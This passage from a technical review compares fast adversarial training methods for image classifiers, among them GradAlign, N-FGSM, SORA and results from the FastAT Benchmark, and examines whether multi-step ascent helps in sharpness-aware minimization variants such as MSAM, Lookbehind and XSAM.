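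Even at 8/255, the random start does not prevent collapse in every network. Teymourian and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS gave 42.48% with a PreActResNet-18, 0.00% with a WideResNet, and an average of 14.15% over three runs with a ResNet-18. The spread of the ResNet-18 results is consistent with two runs collapsing and one not. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, although they did not repeat this with other random seeds.

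### GradAlign: penalizing the bend directly

Shortening the step does nothing to stop the loss surface from bending. GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty for the bending itself:

> Ω = average of [ 1 − cos( ∇x L(w, x, y), ∇x L(w, x + η, y) ) ]

The noise η is again uniform between −ε and ε, so Ω is 1 minus the gradient alignment. Training minimizes the usual loss on FGSM examples plus λΩ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

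GradAlign's cosine term depends only on the directions of the gradients. A gradient-norm penalty makes the network less sensitive to changes in the input, whereas GradAlign only requires the gradient to point in the same direction throughout the region. GradAlign also picks its comparison point at random, which avoids the iterative search that some earlier linearity penalties needed.

The cost comes from differentiating the penalty. Write g and g′ for the two input gradients. Both depend on the weights, so the chain rule gives

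> ∇w Ω = − (∂g/∂w)ᵀ (∂cos/∂g) − (∂g′/∂w)ᵀ (∂cos/∂g′), averaged over examples

The matrix ∂g/∂w holds second derivatives of the loss, once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. Automatic differentiation software doesn't build this matrix, but it must store the backward computation that produced g and differentiate through it, which is the double backpropagation mentioned earlier. Plain FGSM training avoids this because it treats the perturbation as a constant. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with double backpropagation took about three times as long as FGSM training.

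In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, GradAlign prevented the collapse at every radius tested, including 24/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10. It matched the clean accuracy of ten-step PGD training, which early stopping often fails to do, and narrowed the gap in robustness. At radii where plain FGSM training doesn't collapse, all the methods did about equally well.

GradAlign did worse in later tests on other data. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and the best accuracy under ten-step PGD was 8.65%. So GradAlign is reliable on the datasets it was developed on, but penalizing changes in gradient direction between random points does not guarantee a useful attack on every dataset.

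### Cheaper remedies

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, modifies FGSM-RS by drawing the noise from a wider range, usually −2ε to 2ε, and not clipping the total perturbation to ε afterwards. The sign step has length ε, and the method uses the same amount of compute as FGSM.

N-FGSM is evidence against the idea that shorter perturbations prevent the collapse. If the noise and the sign step are roughly independent, the average squared change per pixel is (2ε)²/3 + ε², which makes the perturbation about 1.53 times as long as FGSM's. Yet N-FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and it reached 29.23% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Teymourian and colleagues attribute its success to perturbations that vary more, especially in length. But the total length can hardly be the reason, because an image has 3,072 pixel values and their independent variations nearly cancel. Under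 the same assumption, the total length varies by only about 1%. Any useful variety must be in the direction or in the changes to individual pixels. The noise may also discourage filters that amplify pixel-level noise, such as the Laplace filter that made the four-filter network collapse.

ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement) has the same aim as GradAlign but compares losses instead of gradients. It picks two random points a and b in the allowed region, and a third point c a random fraction s of the way from a to b. The penalty is

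> ( L(c) − (1 − s) L(a) − s L(b) )²

The penalty is zero for a linear loss. The humped loss in the earlier example was ℓ(t) = 0.5 + 6t(1 − t). If a is at t = 0, b is at t = 1 and c is halfway between them, the loss is 2.0 at c and 0.5 at a and b, so the penalty is 1.5² = 2.25. Computing the penalty takes three extra forward passes but no double backpropagation.

The penalty's weight is hard to set because the penalty's size depends on the scale of the loss. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE's recommended range of weights often caused numerical overflow in WideResNets. In their CIFAR-10 runs, a weight of 1,000 gave the best accuracy, while PathMNIST needed a larger one.

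ZeroGrad leaves pixels unchanged in the attack if their gradient is small. This makes sense because, when the loss is curved, a full step on such a pixel can lower the loss. For example, if the gradient is (2, −0.5), the step is 0.1 per pixel, and the second derivative along each pixel is −20 with no interaction between the pixels, then the full sign step moves the first pixel in a direction that changes the loss by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It also moves the second pixel, which changes the loss by 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 and makes the example easier. ZeroGrad would drop the second move if 0.5 were below its threshold.

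The right threshold depends on the curvature, which varies between datasets and during training. A related method, MultiGrad, needs no threshold. It computes gradients from several random starts, usually three, and perturbs only the pixels where all the gradient signs agree. This multiplies the memory needed for the attack.

Mehouachi and Jabari also reduce the influence of small gradient entries, but gradually, by replacing the infinity norm with a p-norm. For finite p, the step that maximizes the linear approximation moves each pixel by an amount proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With p = 3 and the gradient above, the first pixel moves twice as far as the second, which puts this step between the sign step and the 2-norm step.

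They also tested the p-norm step in a recipe with a noisy start and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs. With the sign step instead, one of three runs collapsed. The other two reached 49.34% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy about 3 points lower than with the p-norm step. One collapse in three runs is limited evidence, but it shows that training with the sign step can collapse even with both the noise and the penalty.

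Other methods adjust the step length for each image. ATAS, from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, keeps a running average v of the squared length of each image's input gradient and uses a step proportional to 1/(c + √v), where c is a small constant. Images with large gradients, which tend to cause the collapse, therefore get shorter steps, but the size of a gradient is a poor guide to how quickly it changes along the step. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues found that ATAS gave high clean accuracy (87.25%) but only 37.25% under AutoAttack, and at 12/255 its average accuracy under ten-step PGD was 12.08%.

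### SORA: measuring curvature with gradients already computed

SORA (Second-Order Adaptive) chooses the step length from an estimate of the curvature. It needs no gradient passes beyond the two that one-step training already runs. The first pass computes the input gradient g at the noisy image, which determines the attack. The second computes the weight gradient at the perturbed image. Extending this second pass back through one more layer, to the pixels, also gives the input gradient g′ there.

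Teymourian and colleagues call the cosine between g and g′ PertAlign. It uses the point that the attack reaches, instead of the random nearby point used in GradAlign, so it measures how much the loss bends in the direction of the attack.

Its relation to curvature takes a few lines to derive. Let p = sign(g), and let H now be the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. After a small step of length α along p, the gradient is approximately

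> g′ ≈ g + αHp

The part of αHp that is parallel to g only changes the gradient's length. The perpendicular part turns the gradient by an angle of about α‖(Hp)⊥‖/‖g‖. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

> 1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) ‖(Hp)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

In FGSM training, PertAlign started to fall at about the same batch as gradient alignment, early enough to serve as a warning without extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using PertAlign instead of frequent PGD tests to decide when to switch temporarily to a multi-step attack.

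PertAlign itself does not give a step length, since it leaves out the curvature along the gradient. For that, SORA compares the slope of the loss along p at the two ends of the step. The slope is p·g = ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the loss along p is quadratic, its second derivative is (p·g′ − ‖g‖₁)/α. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

> α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

For the humped loss ℓ(t) = 0.5 + 6t(1 − t), the slope is 6 at the start of a full step (α = 1) and −6 at the end. The formula gives a step of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which lands exactly on the peak that FGSM steps over. For a linear loss, the two slopes are equal, so there is no peak and SORA uses the largest step allowed.

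The actual algorithm uses this formula loosely. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to each pixel, and compute g at the noisy image.
2. For each pixel, draw a step length uniformly between 0 and α*, and move the pixel that far in the direction of sign(g). Clip only to the valid range of pixel values.
3. Run the second gradient pass, update the weights, and keep g′.
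4. Update a running average v of the slope ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁, and set α* for the next batch to α₀/(1 − v), but no higher than α_max.

If v is 1 or more, α* is α_max. The default settings are α₀ = 0.02 and α_max = 2ε, with a weight of 0.05 on each new batch in the running average. All images share the same α*, which is computed from earlier batches and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by noting that the weights change little in one update and that the collapse affects all images together.

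With these settings, SORA often doesn't adapt its step size. With ε = 8/255, α_max is about 0.063, so the cap applies until v drops below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step in all but a few early batches. In that case it is effectively like N-FGSM, with random noise and no clipping to ε, and it performs about the same.

The following AutoAttack accuracies, in percent, are averages over three runs of a PreActResNet-18. TissueMNIST consists of grayscale images of kidney cells, and its perturbation radius is 3/255 instead of 8/255.

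| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TissueMNIST | PathMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 42.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 20.67 | 15.51 | 0.77 |
| ZeroGrad | 43.05 | 20.81 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| ELLE | 40.63 | 19.70 | 42.67 | 34.60 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 21.75 | 48.15 | 1.90 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 21.56 | 47.06 | 35.54 |
| PGD-10 | 46.15 | 22.88 | 48.56 | 50.70 |

PathMNIST is the dataset where SORA makes a real difference, and it kept changing its step length there during training. In an ablation on that dataset, removing the step-length rule lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step length for each pixel lowered it only to 45.35%. So the gain comes from the curvature estimate. Variety, which Teymourian and colleagues also emphasize, seems to matter much less, at least in the step lengths.

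Still, α₀ and the averaging weight were chosen using PathMNIST, so the PathMNIST column is not an independent test. With α₀ = 0.05 and the same cap, accuracy under ten-step PGD was only about 20% to 24%. The chosen settings carried over to three other convolutional networks on PathMNIST, where SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.73% to 38.94% and N-FGSM's was 8.77% to 18.98%. On TissueMNIST, for which nothing was tuned, N-FGSM did slightly better than SORA.

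A shorter step also helps N-FGSM on PathMNIST, where halving it raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.84% to 37.08%. The same change lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA's practical advantage is therefore that the same settings work on both datasets. A method that needs several trial runs to find a safe step length loses much of its speed advantage over PGD training.

### The FastAT Benchmark

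Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, training schedules and extra data. The *FastAT Benchmark*, released in April 2026, reimplements 21 training methods, including PGD, in one codebase. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, data augmentation and label smoothing, and no additional data. The benchmark also keeps a running average of the weights and reports the mean of three runs.

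These are the CIFAR-10 results for the main methods discussed here, the three best one-step methods, and PGD:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 44 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 49 |
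| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 117 |

GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM, close to the original estimate, and its advantage over N-FGSM was smaller than the variation between runs. There is little reason to use double backpropagation on this dataset.

The three best one-step methods all penalize differences between the network's outputs at nearby points. NuAT puts the differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images into a matrix, with one row per image, and penalizes the sum of the matrix's singular values. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training and penalizes the change in output between the start and the end of the attack. LIET also penalizes changes in output and removes label information during training, which addresses the concern that FGSM perturbations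 can reveal the correct class.

However, a ranking on CIFAR-10 alone would be misleading. NuAT fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. LIET reached 26.64% and 19.88% on the same datasets, close to PGD with weight averaging, which reached 26.90% and 19.77%.

### How checkpoint selection hides collapses

The *FastAT Benchmark* compares methods meant to fix the collapse of FGSM training, yet plain FGSM scores 37.28% in it. This is because the benchmark sets aside 1,000 training images, measures accuracy on them under ten-step PGD, and tests the checkpoint with the highest accuracy instead of the network from the end of training. If a run collapses at epoch 20, the reported result comes from a network saved before the collapse. That network has had less training, which probably explains why FGSM's clean accuracy was only 69.17%, when most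 other methods were between 75% and 85%. Teymourian and colleagues report 0.00% under AutoAttack for FGSM training with the same type of network.

Choosing the best checkpoint makes an unstable method look only mediocre, though it is reasonable for someone who wants a usable network. Pan, who co-authored the benchmark, checked its accuracy curves epoch by epoch and found 11 CIFAR-10 runs that had collapsed. Weight averaging makes such collapses harder to notice. In four of these runs, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the ordinary weights, and in the other seven the averaged weights stayed robust until the end of training.

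A large standard deviation is often the only visible sign of collapse. Choosing a checkpoint with a weak attack can return a collapsed network without revealing the problem. ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is about what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give. Under ten-step PGD, it averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46 points. So at least one network seems to have resisted the attack used to choose the checkpoint while having almost no real robustness.

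### Do one-step methods match PGD?

Whether the one-step methods match PGD depends on whether PGD uses weight averaging. Without averaging, PGD reaches 44.33%, almost 6 points below NuAT and more than 3 points below N-FGSM. With averaging, it reaches 50.49%, 0.4 points above NuAT and 2.7 points above N-FGSM. Averaging added about one minute to PGD's training time, and the 6-point gain is larger than any gap between PGD with averaging and the good one-step methods.

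The *FastAT Benchmark* states that every method uses weight averaging, although it lists PGD both with and without it. The one-step methods benefit from averaging, so the fair comparison is with the higher PGD result. In that comparison, the best one-step methods fall just short of PGD on CIFAR-10 but take well under half the time. Teymourian and colleagues also found PGD-10 ahead of N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, by about 2 points.

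Pan has since closed most of the remaining gap by combining two output penalties with the weight resets described earlier. One penalizes the squared difference between each image's clean and perturbed outputs, and the other is NuAT's penalty on the whole batch. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. The method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights if accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, with at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

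None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with resets collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, nearly equal to the benchmark's 50.49% for PGD. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.15%, slightly above PGD's 26.90%, with roughly half the computation. Training still uses a single-step attack, but the safeguard needs a multi-step attack to detect when the single-step attack has stopped working.

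### Starting from a pretrained network

The benchmark trains every network from scratch, but FGSM training can be much more stable when it starts from a pretrained network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 on Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, ended with almost no robustness to PGD. Fine-tuning pretrained networks at the same radius did not collapse. FGSM remained stable at radii below 24/255 when training changed only the biases, and below 16/255 when it changed only adapters (small added modules).

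These limits are well above the 6/255 at which plain FGSM stops working on CIFAR-10, though the networks and datasets are different. One likely reason is that fine-tuning so few weights makes the network less able to curve the loss surface. That would also fit the lower limit for adapters, which can change the network's function more than biases can. Even at radii where FGSM fine-tuning did not collapse, it was sometimes worse than PGD. The gap was much larger at 16/255 than at 12/255, even for bias-only training, which was still stable at 16/255.

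## Does taking more ascent steps help?

In adversarial training, taking more ascent steps helps when a single step fails, and most of the benefit comes from the second step. In SAM, extra steps find weight perturbations with a higher loss but hardly change the test error.

### More steps on the inputs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one, two and ten ascent steps and tested each network with a 50-step PGD attack. They averaged the results over five runs and did not use early stopping.

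| Training method | PGD accuracy at ε = 8/255 (%) | PGD accuracy at ε = 16/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10 ± 0.56 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43 ± 0.40 | 9.92 ± 14.00 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 ± 0.79 | 33.24 ± 0.52 |

At 8/255, a network trained with one ascent step has no robustness, but with two steps it is almost as robust as with PGD-10. The other eight steps add only 1.6 points and increase the number of gradient passes per update from 3 to 11.

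The humped loss from earlier, ℓ(t) = 0.5 + 6t(1 − t), shows why a second gradient helps so much. FGSM goes straight to t = 1, where the loss is 0.5. PGD-2 first goes to t = 0.5, where the slope is zero, so it stays at the peak, with a loss of 2.0. PGD-10, with steps of 0.2, ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, where the loss is 1.94. Training on the points reached by either PGD-2 or PGD-10 would flatten the hump.

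Two steps are not always enough to prevent collapse. At 16/255, the mean and standard deviation for PGD-2 roughly match what two robust runs and three collapsed runs would give. PGD-2's accuracy also varied widely on SVHN at 12/255 (14.30 ± 13.34%), while PGD-10 reached 38.32%. At 16/255, each PGD-2 step has length 8/255, which is already too long for plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, while PGD-10's steps are only 3.2/255. Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 raised its accuracy at 16/255 to 29.80%. At that radius, FGSM-RS with early stopping alone is still about 8 points behind PGD-10.

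The length of the steps also matters. At 8/255, PGD-2 with a random start reached 45.06% with steps of ε/2 and 48.07% with steps of ε. Without the random start, it reached 48.43% with steps of ε/2. Two half-steps from a random point probably do worse because they often leave pixels short of the limit. Choosing the wrong step length here reduces robustness more than cutting PGD-10 to two steps.

PGD's advantage comes from its extra gradients, not from being able to stop inside the allowed region, since PGD-10 training worked just as well when every perturbation had to end at a corner. With 3,072 pixel values, the region has 2^3072 corners, so PGD can still end at many corners other than the one FGSM produces.

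### More steps on the weights

Foret and colleagues also tested extra ascent steps in SAM, training a WideResNet with one to five projected steps and repeating each setting 20 times.

| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10 test error (%) | CIFAR-100 test error (%) | Estimated sharpness on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.77 ± 0.03 | 16.72 ± 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.76 ± 0.03 | 16.59 ± 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.73 ± 0.04 | 16.62 ± 0.09 | 1.49 |
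| 5 | 2.77 ± 0.03 | 16.60 ± 0.06 | 2.26 |

The number of ascent steps made no difference on CIFAR-10. Foret and colleagues consider the improvement from extra steps on CIFAR-100 statistically significant, but it is only about 0.1 points. By comparison, switching from SGD to SAM lowered a WideResNet's CIFAR-100 error by 2.3 points (from 18.8% to 16.5%) with basic data augmentation.

The values in the sharpness column are much higher for networks trained with extra steps. Much of this increase may come from a better search, because each row used its own number of steps to search for the worst perturbation. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, therefore measured all their networks with the same one-step search. Sharpness was 0.0048 after one-step training and between 0.0081 and 0.0096 after training with two, three or five steps. The standard deviations were about 0.003, and accuracy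 was 97.3% or 97.4% in every case.

A one-step measurement favors the network that trained against one-step perturbations, though. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Multi-step Ascent in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the training loss with searches of different strengths. On CIFAR-100 they found:

| Ascent steps in training | Loss at the weights | Loss after a one-step search | Loss after a five-step search |
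| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.744 | 1.416 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.810 | 1.280 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.816 | 1.262 |

Multi-step training lowered the worst-case loss, which SAM is designed to minimize, as measured by the stronger search. But it also raised the ordinary training loss and did not improve test accuracy, which was 85.44% with one step and 84.91% with two.

### How much does one step miss?

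In their 2022 study of SAM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the sharpness found by one ascent step and by 100 steps, at ρ = 0.1. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without SAM, with 1,024 examples sharing each perturbation, one step underestimated sharpness by a factor of up to ten. The gap seems smaller for SAM-trained networks. In the CIFAR-100 results above, one step raises the one-step network's loss by 0.578 and five steps raise it by 1.250, so one step finds nearly half of the five-step increase. For CIFAR-10, it finds about 70%.

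Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained networks with ten ascent steps. On CIFAR-10, this mainly lowered the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05 and did not noticeably improve test error.

A less accurate ascent step does little harm either. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports equivalent performance when using only 20% of the batch to compute the ascent step, which gives a noisier estimate of the uphill direction for the whole batch.

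The SAM update would also match its objective more closely if it included the gradient terms it normally drops, which describe how the perturbation changes with the weights. Foret and colleagues tested this on a small WideResNet. The updates with and without these terms pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training, but differed more near convergence. The network trained without the extra terms reached the lower test error.

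### A quadratic example

A loss with two weights shows how a second step can add so little. Let

> L(a, b) = (10a² + b²)/2

and suppose the current weights are (0.01, 1) and the radius is 0.5. The loss is 0.50 and the gradient is (0.1, 1), which points almost entirely along b. The loss curves ten times as strongly along a, but the gradient hardly shows this because a is close to its minimum.

| Search | End point | Loss |
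| --- | --- | --- |
| One step of 0.5 | (0.060, 1.498) | 1.14 |
| Two steps of 0.25 | (0.102, 1.490) | 1.16 |
| A move of 0.5 along a alone | (0.510, 1.000) | 1.80 |
| Exact maximum | (0.498, 1.109) | 1.85 |

After the first half-step, the gradient is (0.35, 1.25), so the second half-step turns somewhat toward a, but half of the allowed length has already been used to move along b. Even infinitely many tiny steps with a total length of 0.5 would reach a loss of only about 1.35. A search that can keep stepping and project back into the region, as PGD does, would eventually reach a loss of 1.85.

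*Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that SAM's step is optimal for the linearized loss but usually not for a second-order approximation. Maximizing the second-order approximation within a fixed radius is a trust-region problem, and its solution depends on the curvature as well as the gradient.

So a small gain from two or three steps does not mean that one step was nearly optimal. But this cannot fully explain SAM's results, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step training and the five-step search on CIFAR-100 both reached considerably higher loss than one step did.

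### Is the radius effectively too large?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a more accurate search makes the same ρ effectively larger. In the quadratic example, one step of length 0.5 reaches a loss of 1.14, while an exact search reaches the same loss within a radius of 0.33. Using the exact search with a radius of 0.5 would train the network against a much stronger perturbation. This fits the shift in the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05.

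It explains why extra steps can hurt when ρ stays the same, but not why they fail to help after ρ has been retuned. The second result must mean that the worst-case loss is an imperfect guide to test error, as the cases where a flatter minimum had a higher test error already suggest. Wen and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimizes Sharpness?*, prove that SAM's two approximations are each misleading on their own but together give the correct effect when the gradients use the full training set. Correcting only one of them may therefore not help.

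Tiwary and Aananth propose a different reason. A single step always ends on the boundary of the allowed region, and they think this makes SAM ignore isolated spikes in the loss closer to the current weights. To test the idea, they replaced SAM's direction with a random one of length 0.05. This gave 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 96.5% for SGD and 97.3% for SAM reported by Foret and colleagues.

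The random perturbation recovered about half of SAM's gain, so the direction matters too. A more direct objection is that Kim, Park and colleagues' multi-step perturbation did no better than a single step, even though they rescaled it to length ρ, which also puts it on the boundary.

### What happens to the gradient

SAM updates the weights with the gradient at the perturbed point and makes no other use of the perturbation. More steps can therefore matter only if they change that gradient. Kim, Park and colleagues compared the gradients after different numbers of steps in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with ρ = 0.1:

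| Ascent steps | Cosine with the gradient at the current weights | Cosine with the gradient after one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The first ascent step turns the gradient by about 62 degrees. Three more steps increase its angle from the original gradient by only about 6 degrees, and the gradients after three and four steps are nearly identical. This is probably a large part of why extra steps change so little. At ρ = 0.5, the cosine between the one-step and two-step gradients falls to about 0.6, so the number of steps should matter more at large radii.

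The change that does occur isn't necessarily useful. Kim, Park and colleagues updated the current weights once with each gradient and measured how much different losses fell. A gradient from a multi-step point lowered the loss at that point effectively, but it lowered the loss at the current weights less than the one-step gradient did. Over a full training run, this would produce the pattern in their CIFAR-100 results, where the five-step loss went down and the ordinary loss went up.

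### Averaging the gradients along the way

A multi-step search already computes a gradient at every intermediate point, and SAM uses only the last one for the update. Kim, Park and colleagues proposed using all of them. Their method, MSAM, replaces the last gradient with an average:

> w ← w − (η/N)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here η is the learning rate and gₙ is the gradient after n of the N ascent steps. The average leaves out the gradient at the current weights. MSAM needs no more gradient passes than N-step SAM.

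| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 96.26 | 82.94 | 76.0 |
| SAM, one step | 96.54 | 85.44 | 76.9 |
| SAM, two steps | 96.58 | 84.91 | 77.1 |
| MSAM, two steps | 96.88 | 86.06 | 77.9 |

The networks are, in order, a ResNet-18, a WideResNet and a ResNet-50. MSAM did no better with three, four or five steps than with two. On CIFAR-10, MSAM also ended in a region with less curvature, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 3.96, compared with 13.60 for one-step SAM and 11.89 for two-step SAM.

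Mordido, Malviya and colleagues (2023), in *Lookbehind-SAM*, also combine the intermediate gradients. They start from the observation that a larger ρ gives flatter minima but a higher training loss, and they want to lower both. Lookbehind keeps two sets of weights, called slow and fast, which are equal at the start of each round. It then does the following on one batch:

1. Take an ascent step of length ρ from the last perturbed point, and compute the gradient at the new point.
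2. Update the fast weights with this gradient, using learning rate η.
3. Repeat both steps until there have been k ascent steps.
4. Move the slow weights a fraction α of the way toward the fast weights, and start the next round from there.

Each ascent step has the full length ρ, so the last perturbed point can be as far as kρ from the slow weights.

Lookbehind had the highest accuracy on all five combinations of network and dataset that Mordido and colleagues tested. The improvement over SAM was largest for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (78.62% against 76.57%) and smallest for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet (70.16% against 70.01%). Unlike ordinary multi-step SAM, Lookbehind tended to keep improving as the number of ascent steps, k, increased. Networks trained with it also kept more of their accuracy when random noise changed the weights after training, as can happen on some energy-efficient hardware.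 Flatness is useful in that setting even if it doesn't reduce test error.

It is less clear why Lookbehind works. With plain SGD, and if every ascent gradient comes from the perturbed weights, the fast weights never influence the gradients. The whole round then reduces to

> w ← w − αη(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

which is MSAM's update with the learning rate multiplied by αk. Yet when Mordido and colleagues tested gradient averaging on the same ResNet-50, it reached only 76.97%, about the same as ordinary multi-step SAM (77.03%). Some of Lookbehind's advantage may therefore come from the size of its updates or from its longer perturbations, not from combining gradients as such. The result also conflicts with the gains that Kim, Park and colleagues found for averaging, so those gains may depend on the training setup.

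### XSAM: searching for the direction of the maximum

Chen and Zhou question SAM's assumption that a gradient computed at one point can be applied at another. A gradient from an arbitrarily distant point would carry almost no information about the loss near the current weights. They argue that SAM's one-step gradient works because, from the current weights, it points closer to the maximum in the neighborhood than the gradient at those weights does.

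The quadratic example shows this effect. Moving 0.5 from (0.01, 1) along the original gradient gives a loss of 1.14. The gradient there is about (0.60, 1.50), and moving 0.5 from the original weights along it gives a loss of 1.26. Chen and Zhou prove that the second gradient always gives a higher loss than the first at large enough distances if a second-order approximation holds, the loss curves upward in every direction, and the two gradients are not parallel. They also prove that some combination of the two gradients gives an even higher loss. Real networks usually have some directions of negative curvature, so the proof covers an idealized case.

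With several ascent steps, the path can bend. The last gradient may then point toward the peak from the point where the search ended, but not from the current weights. Chen and Zhou say this is why multi-step SAM performs worse than expected.

This cannot happen in the quadratic example, where each ascent step turns the gradient further toward the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient after two half-steps reaches 1.43 when applied from the original weights. Extra steps can make the direction worse only if the curvature changes along the path. Chen and Zhou demonstrate such a case in a simulation with two weights. Their evidence from real networks is weaker, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 80.93 ± 0.11% with one step to 80.65 ± 0.26% with four.

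Their method, XSAM (explicit sharpness-aware minimization), searches for the direction of the maximum and moves the weights the opposite way. It is not the same as *X-SAM* (2026), which corrects the gradient with the Hessian's dominant eigenvector. XSAM works as follows:

1. Take k ascent steps from the weights w, where k can be 1, and compute the gradient g_k at the final point.
2. Let v₀ be the unit vector from w toward that point, v₁ the unit vector along g_k, and ψ the angle between them.
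3. At the first update of each epoch, measure the loss at distance ρₘ from w in 20 to 40 directions v(α), and keep the α with the highest loss.
4. Move the weights a distance η‖g_k‖ in the direction −v(α). Use the same α until the next epoch, but recompute v₀ and v₁ at every update.

The directions all lie in the plane that contains v₀ and v₁:

> v(α) = [ sin((1 − α)ψ) v₀ + sin(αψ) v₁ ] / sin ψ

Setting α = 0 gives the direction toward the point the ascent reached, and α = 1 gives SAM's usual direction. Larger values rotate the direction past SAM's, and the search normally goes up to 2 or 4. The search radius ρₘ is set separately from the ascent step length.

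In the quadratic example, with one ascent step and ρₘ = 0.5, a search up to α = 4 finds a loss of 1.84, almost the true maximum of 1.85. This is easy with only two weights because the plane contains every direction, but in a network with millions of weights, the plane is a tiny part of the neighborhood.

Each direction requires one forward pass, but the best α changes slowly enough that one search per epoch is sufficient. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 hours with SAM.

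With one ascent step, XSAM beat SAM on all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets, by 0.15 to 1.01 percentage points. The largest gain was with a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, from 62.81% to 63.82%. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet improved from 77.04% to 77.22%.

Chen and Zhou also compared multi-step methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They gave all updates the same length as SAM's and divided the best one-step radius evenly among the k ascent steps. LSAM is their version of Lookbehind, which sums the normalized intermediate gradients.

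| Test accuracy (%) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM | 80.93 ± 0.11 | 80.91 ± 0.10 | 80.65 ± 0.26 |
| LSAM | 80.93 ± 0.11 | 80.94 ± 0.09 | 80.74 ± 0.18 |
| MSAM | 80.93 ± 0.11 | 81.18 ± 0.06 | 81.01 ± 0.09 |
| XSAM | 81.27 ± 0.07 | 81.44 ± 0.09 | 81.37 ± 0.24 |

### A better maximum or a better use of gradients?

MSAM's gain must come from how it uses the gradients rather than from finding a better maximum. It visits the same kinds of points as multi-step SAM and gives part of the weight to gradients from earlier points, where the loss is usually lower. The gain is modest, at 0.27 points over SAM with two steps in Chen and Zhou's comparison. LSAM gained almost nothing there, which supports the suspicion that Lookbehind's larger improvements depend partly on the length of its updates or perturbations.

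XSAM is harder to classify because it does search for a higher loss, but it never computes a gradient at the maximum it finds and uses the search only to decide how to combine v₀ and v₁. Chen and Zhou also tested a version without the search, fixing α for the whole run at the best of 17 values. This version beat SAM too, though by less than XSAM did. So part of the improvement comes from a better combination of directions, and the rest from adjusting that combination during training.

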